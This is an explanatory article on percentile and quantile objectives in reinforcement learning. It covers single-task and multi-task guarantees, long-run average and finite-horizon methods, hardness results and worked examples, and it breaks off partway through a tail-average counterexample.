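# Percentile objectives in reinforcement learning, for single tasks and for distributions of tasks

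## What a percentile objective promises

A percentile objective requires a decision-making agent to reach a stated reward with at least a stated probability. The more common objective is to maximize the average reward. A hospital might want a treatment plan that improves health by a set amount in nine patients out of ten. A software company might want an agent that does acceptably on 95% of its customers' jobs. *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* (Filar, Krass and Ross, 1989) traces the idea, for rewards averaged over the long run, to a paper that Filar published in 1983. Finance has long used the same quantity under the name value-at-risk. The idea has since entered reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions bring reward.

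In a percentile objective, "with probability 90%" can refer to the randomness in a single attempt, the designer's uncertainty about how the environment works, or the mix of tasks the agent will face. A policy can do well under one of these readings and badly under another.

### Decisions, rewards and averages

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and collects a reward. The process then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action given the current state or the whole history so far.

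One run of a policy π produces a sequence of rewards, and the return R(π) combines them into a single number. Filar and colleagues use the long-run average reward per step, while others add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) uses a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Under each definition the return is a random variable, because two runs of the same policy can produce different rewards. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[R(π)], which is the mean return over all possible runs.

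For some decisions, the mean is the wrong objective. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor give the example of a driver who must choose a route to the airport in time for a flight, when the time on each stretch of road is random. To use invented numbers, suppose the gate closes in 60 minutes. The motorway takes 40 minutes on eight days out of ten and 90 minutes on the other two, while the back roads always take 55. The motorway's mean is 50 minutes, so an agent that maximises expected return, with a reward of −1 per minute, will take it and miss the plane one day in five, even though the back roads would always get it there in time.

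Filar and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms: a policy with the best possible mean can have an unacceptably high probability of a low return, which the mean does not reveal. They add that ignoring this risk is not always a fault. A firm that makes the same small bet thousands of times can reasonably consider only the mean. Xu and Mannor also draw support from empirical research in which people treat risk mainly as the chance of falling short of a goal they had set.

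### Two ways to state the objective

A percentile objective combines a target reward y with a guarantee level p, which is the required probability of reaching y. A designer can fix either one and maximize the other.

With the guarantee level fixed, the agent looks for the highest target that it can promise:

y\*(p) = the largest y for which some policy π satisfies Pr(R(π) ≥ y) ≥ p.

With the target fixed, the agent looks for the best chance of reaching it:

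p\*(y) = the largest value of Pr(R(π) ≥ y) over all policies π.

The driver with a plane to catch has a fixed target, y = −60, which the back roads meet with probability 1 and the motorway with probability 0.8. A courier company that wants to advertise a delivery time fixes the guarantee level p instead. At p = 0.9, it can promise 90 minutes by the motorway and 55 by the back roads, so it sends its vans by the back roads. At p = 0.8, it can promise 40 minutes by the motorway, so it sends them that way.

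Raising the target reward can never raise the certainty of reaching it. Filar and colleagues therefore begin with a more modest question, whether any policy can reach a given reward y with a given probability p. Their controller wants a policy that is "good enough", and they compare the controller to a statistician testing a hypothesis, who would like to make both kinds of error rare but usually cannot.

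Solving the fixed-guarantee problem produces a guaranteed value y along with the policy, which is a large part of the appeal. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel et al., 2019) points out that if y is too low, practitioners can gather more data or try another method before they deploy the policy. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives examples of percentile thinking in practice: a physician treating a cautious patient, a cloud provider that wants to satisfy 99% of its customers, and the 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, which adopted value-at-risk for setting banks' market-risk capital requirements.

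The promise limits how often the agent misses the target, but not by how much. If the motorway's bad days took 300 minutes instead of 90, the company could still promise 40 minutes at p = 0.8. Two related objectives do take the size of the misses into account. The tail average (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR) is the mean result over the worst share ε of cases, where ε = 1 − p is the tail share, the fraction of cases that may miss the target. The worst-case objective maximises the result in the single worst case considered. Behzadian and colleagues note that the percentile objective becomes the worst case at a guarantee level of 1 and the median at 0.5.

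### Chance in the run, the model and the task

So far, the only randomness has been in the run. The designer knows the MDP exactly, fixes a policy, and asks how often its return reaches y. This is an outcome-level percentile, the kind that Filar and colleagues, Xu and Mannor, and Li and colleagues study.

Usually the designer does not know the MDP exactly and has to estimate its transition probabilities and rewards from limited data. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, apply the percentile to this second source of doubt. After seeing the data, the designer holds a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the model's parameters. Each candidate model M gives the policy some expected return, ρ(π, M). A model-level percentile asks for the highest y such that

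Pr over models M [ρ(π, M) ≥ y] ≥ p.

The expected return is inside the probability, so the objective averages over the randomness of individual runs before taking the percentile. Xu and Mannor illustrate this with many identical machines that share the same unknown parameters. The guarantee concerns the average reward across the machines, and any one of them may still perform very badly.

If the motorway's 50-minute mean were known for certain, the motorway would pass a model-level test of "at most 60 minutes" at any guarantee level, but the driver who took it would still miss one plane in five. More data narrows the posterior but doesn't remove the accidents on the road.

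Chance can enter in a third place when one agent has to handle many tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents at DeepMind on a vast family of simulated games called XLand, and compared them by percentiles taken across games. A task-level percentile asks for the highest y such that

Pr over tasks x [score(π, x) ≥ y] ≥ p.

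The score on a task is again an average over runs. It is usually normalised by dividing the agent's result by an estimate of the best achievable result on that task, because rewards in one game may be a hundred times larger than in another.

Model-level and task-level percentiles thus share a structure, an inner average and an outer percentile. The inner step does not have to be an average, however. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a framework in which the designer picks one risk measure for the inner step and another for the outer. A cautious driver with poor traffic data might well want this, having reason to worry both about bad luck in traffic and about errors in the traffic estimates.

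### Four tasks, two policies

An example shows how much the choice of level matters. An agent faces four equally likely tasks, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Policy A succeeds with probability 0.95 on three of the tasks and 0.15 on the fourth. Policy B succeeds with probability 0.75 on all four.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all runs, pooled | 75% | 75% |
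| Share of tasks with success probability at least 0.7 | 75% | 100% |
| Share of tasks with success probability at least 0.9 | 75% | 0% |
| Highest target met on at least 75% of tasks | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Highest target met on at least 90% of tasks | 0.15 | 0.75 |

When runs are pooled across tasks, both policies succeed three times out of four, so they have the same mean, the same outcome-level percentiles and the same outcome-level tail averages. Telling them apart requires knowing which task each success or failure came from.

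Across tasks, the difference between the policies is large, but which one does better depends on the target. Policy B meets any target above 0.15 and up to 0.75 on all four tasks, while policy A meets it on three. For targets above 0.75 and up to 0.95, policy A still succeeds on three tasks, but policy B succeeds on none. Raising the target from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore changes the preferred policy from B to A. The task-level tail average is steadier, favoring B for every tail share below 1. Over the worse half of the tasks, for example, it is 0.55 for A and 0.75 for B.

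The right reading depends on who experiences the failures. Suppose the tasks belong to four customers, each of whom brings the same task every day. Under policy A, three of them get excellent service and the fourth gets a product that fails 85% of the time, so no customer sees the pooled success rate of 75%. If each customer instead comes once, with a task drawn at random, every customer has a 75% chance of success under either policy and has no reason to prefer one.

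The same table can also describe uncertainty about the model. Suppose there is a single task, and each policy's four success probabilities come from four candidate models that are equally plausible given the data. "75% of tasks" then becomes a 75% degree of belief. Only one of the models is true, so a designer who deploys policy A runs a one-in-four risk that it will fail 85% of the time for as long as it is used. Further data could identify the true model, but there is no such uncertainty to resolve in the four-customer version, where all four tasks are real.

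### What "NP-hard" means

Some percentile problems are easy to solve and others are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November 2026.

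Xu and Mannor proved that it is NP-hard to maximise the probability that the total reward of a run reaches a target. Delage and Mannor proved that the model-level problem is also NP-hard under general uncertainty about the parameters, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Unless P equals NP, no method for either problem can be both fast and exact on every instance, but fast approximations and fast exact methods for special cases may still exist.

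"NP-hard" has never meant "needs exponential time", though older writing often uses it that way. This shorthand has become riskier since October 2026, when OpenAI published its AI's proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a machine check in the proof system Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The new algorithm still takes longer than any fixed power of the input size, so P versus NP stays open. It also has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory.

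### A word with two meanings

In their 1989 paper, Filar and colleagues write that a policy achieves "the target level k at percentile α", where the percentile is the probability of reaching the target. They use the term the same way in their better-known 1995 journal article. In most later work, the percentile is the reward. For example, Li and colleagues use the 0.10 quantile of a patient's total reward to mean the amount of health that the patient has at least a 90% probability of gaining. "Raising the percentile" therefore means requiring more certainty in the early papers and a better result in the later ones.

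From here on, "percentile" means a reward value, the highest target that a policy meets with probability at least p, where p is the guarantee level. "Quantile" and "value-at-risk" are other names for this value. A guarantee level of 90% corresponds to the 10th percentile, so a stricter guarantee means a lower percentile.

| Work | Probability ranges over | Target | Guarantee level | "Percentile" or "quantile" refers to |
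|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filar and colleagues | runs | k | α | the probability |
| Xu and Mannor | runs | V | α | (they write "probabilistic goal") |
| Li and colleagues | runs | the quantile | 90% for the 0.10 quantile | the reward |
| Delage and Mannor | models | y | 1 − ε | the reward |
| Behzadian and colleagues | models | y | 1 − δ | the reward |
| Stooke and colleagues | tasks | score at the kth percentile | (100 − k)% | the normalised score |

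The letter k stands for a reward in the first row and for a rank between 0 and 50 in the last.

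## Guaranteeing a long-run average reward

When the return is a long-run average, a designer who knows the MDP can compute the highest target for any guarantee level exactly and quickly. Filar and colleagues published the method for a single reward in 1989. In a 1995 article, they considered agents that collect several kinds of reward at once, but solved only part of that problem.

The return of a run is

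R = lim inf, as N → ∞, of (1/N) · [r(X₁, A₁) + … + r(X_N, A_N)],

where X_n and A_n are the state and the action at step n. If the running average settles down to some number, R is that number. If it keeps swinging, the lower limit (lim inf) is the lowest level that it keeps coming back to.

One construction answers all three questions that Filar and colleagues pose: whether any policy reaches a target y at guarantee level p, what y\*(p) is, and what p\*(y) is.

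Filar's 1983 paper used expected long-run frequencies instead of probabilities because the theory needed to handle the probabilities did not yet exist. The two can differ. If an agent earns a satisfactory reward in 90% of steps, averaged over all runs, then every run may be satisfactory in 90% of its steps, or 90% of runs may be satisfactory in every step and the other 10% in none.

Ross and Varadarajan drew the same distinction for limits on cost. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, they compared a limit on the expected average cost with a limit that the run itself must respect with probability one, and found that the two agree for some MDPs but require different policies in many others. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), when the limit is on an expectation, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle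 that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. An expected limit lets savings on one branch offset an overrun on another, so the right action on one branch can depend on what would have happened on the other, a problem that limits on the run itself avoid.

### Splitting the states into classes

Ross and Varadarajan supplied the theory that Filar lacked in 1983. They showed that the states of any finite MDP divide in exactly one way into strongly communicating classes and a set of leftover transient states. Within a strongly communicating class, the agent can get from any state to any other using only actions that carry no risk of leaving the class. Under any policy, a run ends up in one of these classes and stays there with probability one. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* uses a similar split to maximise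 the mean reward while keeping the average cost of every run under a limit.

An agent can still choose to leave a class if one of the class's states has an action that leads outside it. A run may therefore pass through several classes before it stays in one for good.

The next step is to find the best long-run average that the agent can earn if it stays in a given class. Let x(s, a) be the fraction of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These fractions are non-negative and add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

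Σ_a x(t, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(t | s, a) · x(s, a) for every state t in the class,

where P(t | s, a) is the probability of moving to t after taking action a in s. The value v of the class is the largest possible Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) under these conditions. Since everything in the problem is linear in x, this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even with many variables.

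A hypothetical machine earns 6 on a day when it runs fast and 4.5 on a day when it runs slowly. After each fast day it breaks down with probability 1/5, and the repair takes a day that earns nothing. Slow days never cause a breakdown. A machine that always runs fast works an average of five days between repairs, so it earns an average of 30 every six days, or 5 a day. Always running slowly earns 4.5 a day, and mixtures of the two fall in between, so v = 5.

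Any one month may go badly, but over an endless run breakdowns occur at their expected rate with probability one, so a machine that always runs fast has a long-run average of 5. The workshop can therefore reach any target up to 5 with probability one, and no policy has a positive probability of exceeding 5.

Filar and colleagues prove that every strongly communicating class behaves in this all-or-nothing way. Bad luck inside a class is never permanent, because the agent can always get back to better states. So a policy that maximises the mean inside a class and settles into one recurring set of states is also the best policy there for every guarantee level. If the whole MDP is a single class, choosing between the mean and the percentile makes no difference.

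### Choosing where the run ends up

The only remaining uncertainty is which class the run settles in. For a fixed target y, a class is good if its value is at least y. Filar and colleagues define a second MDP that keeps the original states, actions and transition probabilities but gives a reward of 1 for every step in a good class and 0 for every other step. A run that settles in a good class has a long-run average of 1 under these rewards, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average is therefore the probability of ending in a good class, and its maximum is p\*(y).

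The percentile problem is now an ordinary problem of optimizing a mean. Such problems always have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning that the agent always takes the same action in a given state. The agent follows this policy until it reaches a good class, then switches to the best policy for that class, which is also stationary and deterministic. The two policies cover different states, so the combined policy is stationary and deterministic too.

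To get every target at once, number the classes so that v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_m, and let φ_j be the highest probability with which any policy can end up in one of the first j classes. Then

y\*(p) = the largest v_j for which φ_j ≥ p,

and p\*(y) = φ_j for every target y above v_{j+1} and up to v_j. Plotted against the guarantee level, the best target is a staircase that only goes down, with at most m steps. The corners of the staircase are the efficient pairs, at which neither the target nor the probability can rise without the other falling. Finding them all takes one linear program per class and at most one 0–1 problem per class.

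Suppose a workshop must make a single choice between its old machine and the new one just described. The old machine earns 2 a day forever. The new machine is sound with probability 0.6, in which case it averages 5 a day, and otherwise it never earns anything. The three classes therefore have long-run average rewards of 5, 2 and 0.

| Target y | Good classes | Best choice | Probability of reaching y |
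|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | none | either | 0 |
| above 2, up to 5 | the class worth 5 | new machine | 0.6 |
| above 0, up to 2 | the classes worth 5 and 2 | old machine | 1 |
| 0 or less | all | either | 1 |

The new machine has the higher mean, at 0.6 × 5 = 3 a day against 2. The efficient pairs are (5, 0.6) and (2, 1), so a workshop that wants a 90% guarantee should keep its old machine and promise 2 a day. The same is true for any guarantee level above 60%. A manager who has no particular level in mind may find the staircase more useful than a single answer, since it shows that moving from 60% certainty to full certainty lowers the guaranteed average from 5 a day to 2, with no options in between.

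The abrupt change in the decision at 0.6 is a drawback. The workshop should buy the new machine at a guarantee level of 60%, but not at 61%. If someone estimated the 0.6 from a small sample of machines, an error of one or two percentage points could reverse the decision. The method cannot account for this error because it treats the model as known.

Deterministic policies are no longer enough when the workshop has two goals for the same reward. Suppose it wants the highest mean that keeps the chance of earning at least 2 a day at 90% or more. If it buys the new machine with probability q, that chance is 1 − 0.4q, so q can be at most 0.25, which gives a mean of 2.25. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study this combination in general. One of their examples is an investor who wants the highest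 expected long-run profit and at least a 95% chance of not making a loss. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but they show that the best policy may need both randomness and memory of the past, even with only one reward.

Drawing lots is an odd way for a single workshop to decide whether to buy new machines, but a company with 400 workshops can apply the same policy by putting new machines in about 100 of them, chosen at random.

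### Several rewards at once

Many designers care about more than one long-run average, such as a computer system's speed and its power consumption. With two returns R₁ and R₂, a guarantee can take two forms. A joint requirement concerns the chance that the same run reaches both targets:

Pr(R₁ ≥ y₁ and R₂ ≥ y₂) ≥ p.

A marginal requirement gives each return its own guarantee level:

Pr(R₁ ≥ y₁) ≥ p₁ and Pr(R₂ ≥ y₂) ≥ p₂.

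Marginal requirements are easier to satisfy, since different runs can reach different targets. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, the requirements can be satisfied without any run reaching both targets. If they are both 0.6, at least 20% of runs must reach both, because the probabilities add up to 1.2.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe a download service whose guarantees naturally fit the marginal form. Free users are promised an expected speed of 1 megabit per second (Mbps), with at least 0.8 Mbps on 60% of connections. Paying users are promised an expected 10 Mbps, with at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%. The operator can rent extra servers and wants to maximize profit while keeping these promises. A single joint requirement cannot express them because the percentages differ.

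Stationary policies, even randomised ones, are no longer sufficient here, because the agent may need to remember an earlier random choice. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two states. In state 1, the agent can stay, which earns one unit of reward 1, or move to state 2, where it remains for ever and earns one unit of reward 2 at each step. Suppose the long-run average of each reward must reach 1 with probability at least 0.5. The agent can achieve this by tossing a coin at the start, then staying for ever on heads and moving on tails. A stationary policy must leave state 1 with the same probability at every step. If that probability is zero, the agent never leaves, and if it is positive, the agent is certain to leave eventually, so either way one of the two requirements fails.

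This example also disproves Chatterjee's 2007 claim that memoryless policies can come arbitrarily close to any achievable combination of expected averages. Here a coin toss achieves expected averages of 0.5 and 0.5, while every memoryless policy gets 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Chatterjee co-wrote the correction. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a general remedy, in which the agent follows one stationary policy and switches to another at a random time.

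Filar, Krass and Ross already knew in 1995 that stationary policies were not enough. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the three solved the marginal problem only for stationary policies in their article that year, and wrote that a general solution would be very useful but was unlikely to be a simple extension of the single-reward case. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, credit the article with also solving the joint problem, except in degenerate cases of a linear program.

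### How later work closed the gaps

Brázdil and colleagues solved the joint problem in full. They proved that if any policy can reach all the targets together with positive probability inside a strongly communicating class, then some policy there reaches them all with probability one. This is the same all-or-nothing rule as for a single reward, so the same method applies. A class is good if the agent can reach all the targets together in it, and the agent maximises its chance of ending in a good class. The computation takes polynomial time, and the best guarantee levels again take only finitely many values.

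However, the policy may require unlimited memory. In a variant of the two-state example, the agent can also move back from state 2 to state 1, and moves in either direction earn nothing. The agent can now bring both averages to 0.5 with probability one by spending one step in each state, then two in each, then three, and so on. As the stays lengthen, the moves become so rare that they don't lower the long-run averages. But the agent has to count the steps in each stay, and that count grows without limit. With finite memory, the agent either settles in one state or keeps moving at a steady rate, which holds the sum of the two averages below 1.

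This hardly matters in practice. A memoryless agent that leaves each state with probability 0.01 at every step averages 0.495 on both rewards. Brázdil and colleagues show that memoryless randomised policies can always get arbitrarily close to the targets without lowering the guarantee level.

The same example shows why the definition of R uses the lower limit. If it used the upper limit, which is the highest level that the running average keeps returning to, the agent could make each stay so long that earlier steps barely affected the average. The average of reward 1 would come close to 1 during each long stay in state 1, and the average of reward 2 would come close to 1 during each long stay in state 2. Randour and colleagues prove that both upper limits would then equal 1. But whenever one average is near 1, the other is near 0, so the agent would not be doing well on both rewards at once.

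Randour and colleagues solved the marginal problem, and Chatterjee and colleagues did so independently. Randour and colleagues call a list of marginal requirements a multi-constraint percentile query. The difficulty is that the all-or-nothing rule now holds only for groups of targets. In one class, the agent might be able to reach targets 1 and 2 together, or target 3 alone, but never all of them. The algorithm finds every maximal group, meaning a set of targets that one policy can reach together with probability one and to which no further target can be added. It then looks for probabilities λ_I, one for each maximal group I, that add up to 1 and satisfy

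Σ λ_I over the groups I that contain target i ≥ p_i, for every target i.

The agent draws a group with these probabilities and follows that group's policy from then on. If the guarantee levels are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it can draw the group {1, 2} with probability 0.7 and the group {3} with probability 0.3. If the third level rises to 0.4, no solution exists, because the sum of 0.7 and 0.4 exceeds 1. In an MDP with several classes, a single linear program computes both these probabilities and the probability of settling in each class.

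With n requirements there can be up to 2ⁿ groups to check, so the running time is exponential in n, though still polynomial in the size of the MDP. Randour and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, since most applications have a very large model and few requirements. If there is only one kind of reward, the running time is no longer exponential in n, however many requirements the designer places on that reward. For example, if the workshop asked for 5 a day with probability 0.3 and 2 a day with probability 0.8, it would have to buy the new machine with probability exactly one half.

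### Why the method needs an endless run

All of these algorithms depend on the fact that rewards earned before a run settles have no effect on its long-run average. This is also the main reason to be careful with their guarantees. A policy that takes a million steps to reach a good class counts as no worse than one that gets there at once, and a guarantee on the long-run average doesn't limit how long this can take.

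When early rewards count, the all-or-nothing rule fails even within a single class. Suppose the machine from the earlier example starts in working order and runs for only two days. Running fast on both days earns 12 with probability 0.8, and 6 if the machine breaks down after the first day. Running slowly and then fast always earns 10.5, because a breakdown on the last evening doesn't reduce the total. The best probability of earning 12 is therefore 0.8, whereas for a long-run average it would have to be 0 or 1. The best action on the first day also depends on the target, even though the machine always starts in the same state.

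With three days, the best action also depends on past earnings. Suppose the target is 16.5 and the machine still works on the second morning. If the workshop earned 6 on the first day, it should run the machine slowly and then fast, which is certain to reach the target. If it earned only 4.5, it needs two fast days and must accept a 20% risk of failure. The agent must therefore track its total earnings as well as its state, and the number of possible totals can grow very quickly with the length of the run. This is why the problem is NP-hard over a finite horizon, even with one reward and one guarantee.

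Meeting several guarantees on total reward at once can be harder still. Randour and colleagues prove that with four kinds of reward, each of which can be positive or negative, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy meets the guarantees on the totals collected on the way to a goal.

For discounted rewards, the difficulty appears even in an MDP with a single state. Suppose the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 at each step, and the designer asks for a discounted sum of at least t with probability one and at most t with probability one. A suitable policy exists only if some endless sequence of zeros and ones has a discounted sum of exactly t. When Randour and colleagues wrote, nobody knew an algorithm that could always decide whether such a sequence exists. Their own algorithm for discounted rewards cuts off each run once the remaining rewards can barely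 affect the sum, and it rounds the sums. It returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", and returns "unknown" only for targets in a narrow band around the true limit. More computing time can narrow this band but can't eliminate it.

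## Guaranteeing the total reward of a single run

When the objective depends on a run's total reward, the best action can depend on the rewards already received, as it did for the machine that ran for three days. Xu and Mannor calculate how much worse an agent does if it ignores those rewards in an MDP with three states and two steps. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent chooses between action a, which gives a reward of 0, and action b, which gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. The target is a total reward of at least 0.

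An agent that always takes a succeeds half the time, when the first reward is +1. An agent that always takes b also succeeds half the time, because it needs +1 at the second step whatever happened at the first. But an agent that takes a after a gain and b after a loss succeeds with probability 0.75, since it keeps every gain and recovers from half of the losses. A policy that depends only on the state cannot do this, because the state before the second step is the same after a gain as after a loss.

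Tossing a coin between a and b doesn't help. A randomised policy amounts to drawing a deterministic policy at random before the run begins, so its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them. Xu and Mannor prove this for every finite horizon. They also prove that the agent needs to know only its current state, the step number and the total reward so far.

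### Why the exact problem is hard

Xu and Mannor prove NP-hardness by reduction from the knapsack problem. Each of n items has a value v_i and a weight w_i, and the question is whether some selection is worth at least V and weighs at most W. In their MDP, the agent meets one item per step and can skip it, earning nothing, or take it, earning v_i. After the agent takes an item, the run continues normally with probability 2^(−w_i) and otherwise enters a bad state, where a large penalty puts the target out of reach.

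Multiplying the survival probabilities adds the weights in the exponent. For example, an agent that takes items of weights 2 and 3 survives with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 = 2^(−5). The agent can therefore reach a total of V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. So a fast method for solving the MDP would also solve the knapsack problem quickly.

This argument has a gap. The probability 2^(−w) takes about w digits to write in binary, and the knapsack problem is hard only when its numbers may be very large, so the MDP could be too long to write down quickly. A newer proof, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026), avoids this problem by using only fair coins. The agent has a single action, which earns w_i at step i if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.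 Each sequence of heads and tails corresponds to a different set of items, so the probability that the total is at most K is the number of sets that weigh at most K, divided by 2ⁿ.

Computing a percentile of this total exactly would mean counting solutions to a knapsack problem, so it is PP-hard. PP is a class of problems that contains all of NP and includes many counting questions. The agent has no decisions to make here, so even evaluating one fixed policy exactly can be hard. Approximate evaluation is much easier. With 10,000 simulated runs, the estimated probability of reaching a given target has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. However, simulation does not solve the harder problem of searching through all the policies.

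### Adding the running total to the state

If every reward is a whole number between −K and K, the total after H steps lies between −HK and HK. Xu and Mannor build a new MDP in which each state is a pair (s, C) of an original state and the total reward so far. The new MDP gives no reward until the last step, when it gives a reward of 1 if C is at least the target y. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of reaching y, which dynamic programming maximizes by working backwards from the last step and finding the action with the highest expected value in each state.

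The new MDP has about 2HK times as many states as the original. With 30 steps and rewards of up to 100, that is 6,000 possible totals for each original state. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time grows with K itself rather than with the number of digits in K. Recording rewards in cents instead of euros therefore makes the new MDP 100 times larger. The algorithm doesn't contradict the hardness results, which rely on very large or very finely divided rewards.

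For rewards that are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round each one down to a multiple of η/H, where η is the error the designer can tolerate in the total reward. The resulting policy reaches y at least as often as any policy reaches y + η. The same approach works for discounted rewards, because the algorithm can ignore rewards after a late enough step.

The larger MDP can also be used to find the policy with the highest mean total reward among those that reach y with probability at least p. The agent now receives two separate rewards at the last step. The first is C, and the second is 1 if C ≥ y and 0 otherwise. A linear program maximises the expected value of the first while keeping the expected value of the second at p or above.

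As with long-run averages, randomising can help when the designer combines a mean with a guarantee. In the three-state example, action b loses 0.5 on average, so always taking a gives the best mean, 0. If the designer requires a 60% chance of reaching the target, then after a loss the agent should take b with probability 0.4, which lowers the mean to −0.1. A deterministic agent would have to take b after every loss, which would lower the mean to −0.25.

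### Passing on the permitted failures

The Quantile MDP of Li and colleagues replaces the running total with a tail share that changes during the run. Let v_t(s, ε) be the highest total that the agent can promise from state s at step t if it may miss in a share ε of runs. When the agent takes an action, it divides this allowance among the possible next states, giving a tail share ε_i to state s_i:

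v_t(s, ε) = max over a and ε₁, …, ε_n of min over i with ε_i < 1 of [r_i + v_{t+1}(s_i, ε_i)],

subject to Σ p_i ε_i ≤ ε,

where p_i is the probability of moving to s_i after action a, and r_i is the reward on the way. The minimum appears because a promise has to hold in every branch that the agent has not given up on. A branch with ε_i = 1 may miss every time, so the minimum leaves it out.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a gambler who first wins or loses $50 with equal probability. The gambler then chooses between a game with a $20 win or loss and one with a $100 win or loss, again with equal probability. Both games have a mean of zero, so an agent that maximises the mean has no reason to prefer either.

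Suppose the gambler wants a 60% guarantee, so ε = 0.4. The calculation starts with the second game. If the gambler may miss the promised reward in fewer than half of the runs from there on, the best promise is −$20, from the smaller game; if in half or more, it is $100, from the larger game.

The gambler then has to divide the allowance between winning and losing the first bet. Each has probability 0.5, so the two tail shares may add up to at most 0.8. Equal shares of 0.4 promise 50 − 20 = $30 after a win but −50 − 20 = −$70 after a loss, so the overall promise is only −$70. With a share of 0 after a win and 0.8 after a loss, the promises are $30 and −50 + 100 = $50. The gambler can therefore promise $30, which is the best possible at this level. Repeating the calculation for every tail share gives the whole range of guarantees:

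| Guarantee level p | Highest total the gambler can promise | Game after a win | Game after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.75 | −$70 | either | $20 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.75 | $30 | $20 | $100 |
| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | $50 | either | $100 |
| 0.25 or less | $150 | $100 | either |

Adjusting the tail share during the run serves the same purpose as keeping a record of past earnings. At the 60% level, the share falls from 0.4 to 0 after a win, which makes the gambler cautious, and rises to 0.8 after a loss, which makes the larger game acceptable.

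If the gambler instead demanded a new 60% guarantee after a loss, they would choose the $20 game and be certain to finish with a loss. The percentile objective is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best to an agent that applies the original guarantee level to the remaining steps.

Some methods avoid this conflict by applying the risk measure separately at every step. Li and colleagues object that the result has no clear relation to the total reward, as the gamble shows. Applying the percentile step by step at the 60% level selects the $20 game after either result and gives a value of −$70. But a gambler who always plays the $20 game finishes with at least −$30 in 75% of runs, and the best policy guarantees $30.

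One backward pass computes the highest total reward that can be guaranteed at every percentile, so a designer can check whether a percentile objective is worth using. Li and colleagues compared these guaranteed totals with the results of the mean-maximising policy in three synthetic examples. In one, the percentile objective allowed a large improvement at most percentiles below the median. In another, it made a significant difference only at the very lowest percentiles, so the mean-maximising policy was already fairly safe. The hardness results still apply to this method, because the number of different guaranteed totals it has to store can grow as quickly as the number of possible totals.

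### Risk measures that break the recursion

Chow and colleagues proposed a similar recursion for the tail average in 2015, but it is wrong. Several later papers adopted it, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that the recursion can return a value that no policy achieves, however finely the algorithm divides the range of tail shares.

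In their counterexample, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The aim is to maximise the mean reward of the worst half of runs. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half consists of the runs that start in state 1, and its mean is 0. If it takes the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that yield −50 and another 30% that yield 10, and its mean is −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the recursion returns 4.

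The error comes from the order of two steps. For a fixed policy, we can compute the tail average correctly by considering every possible mix of the two starting states in the worst half and keeping the lowest result. Let ζ be the proportion from state 1. The certain 0 gives 10 − 10ζ, which has a minimum of 0 at ζ = 1. The gamble gives the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50, which has a minimum of −14 at ζ = 0.4.

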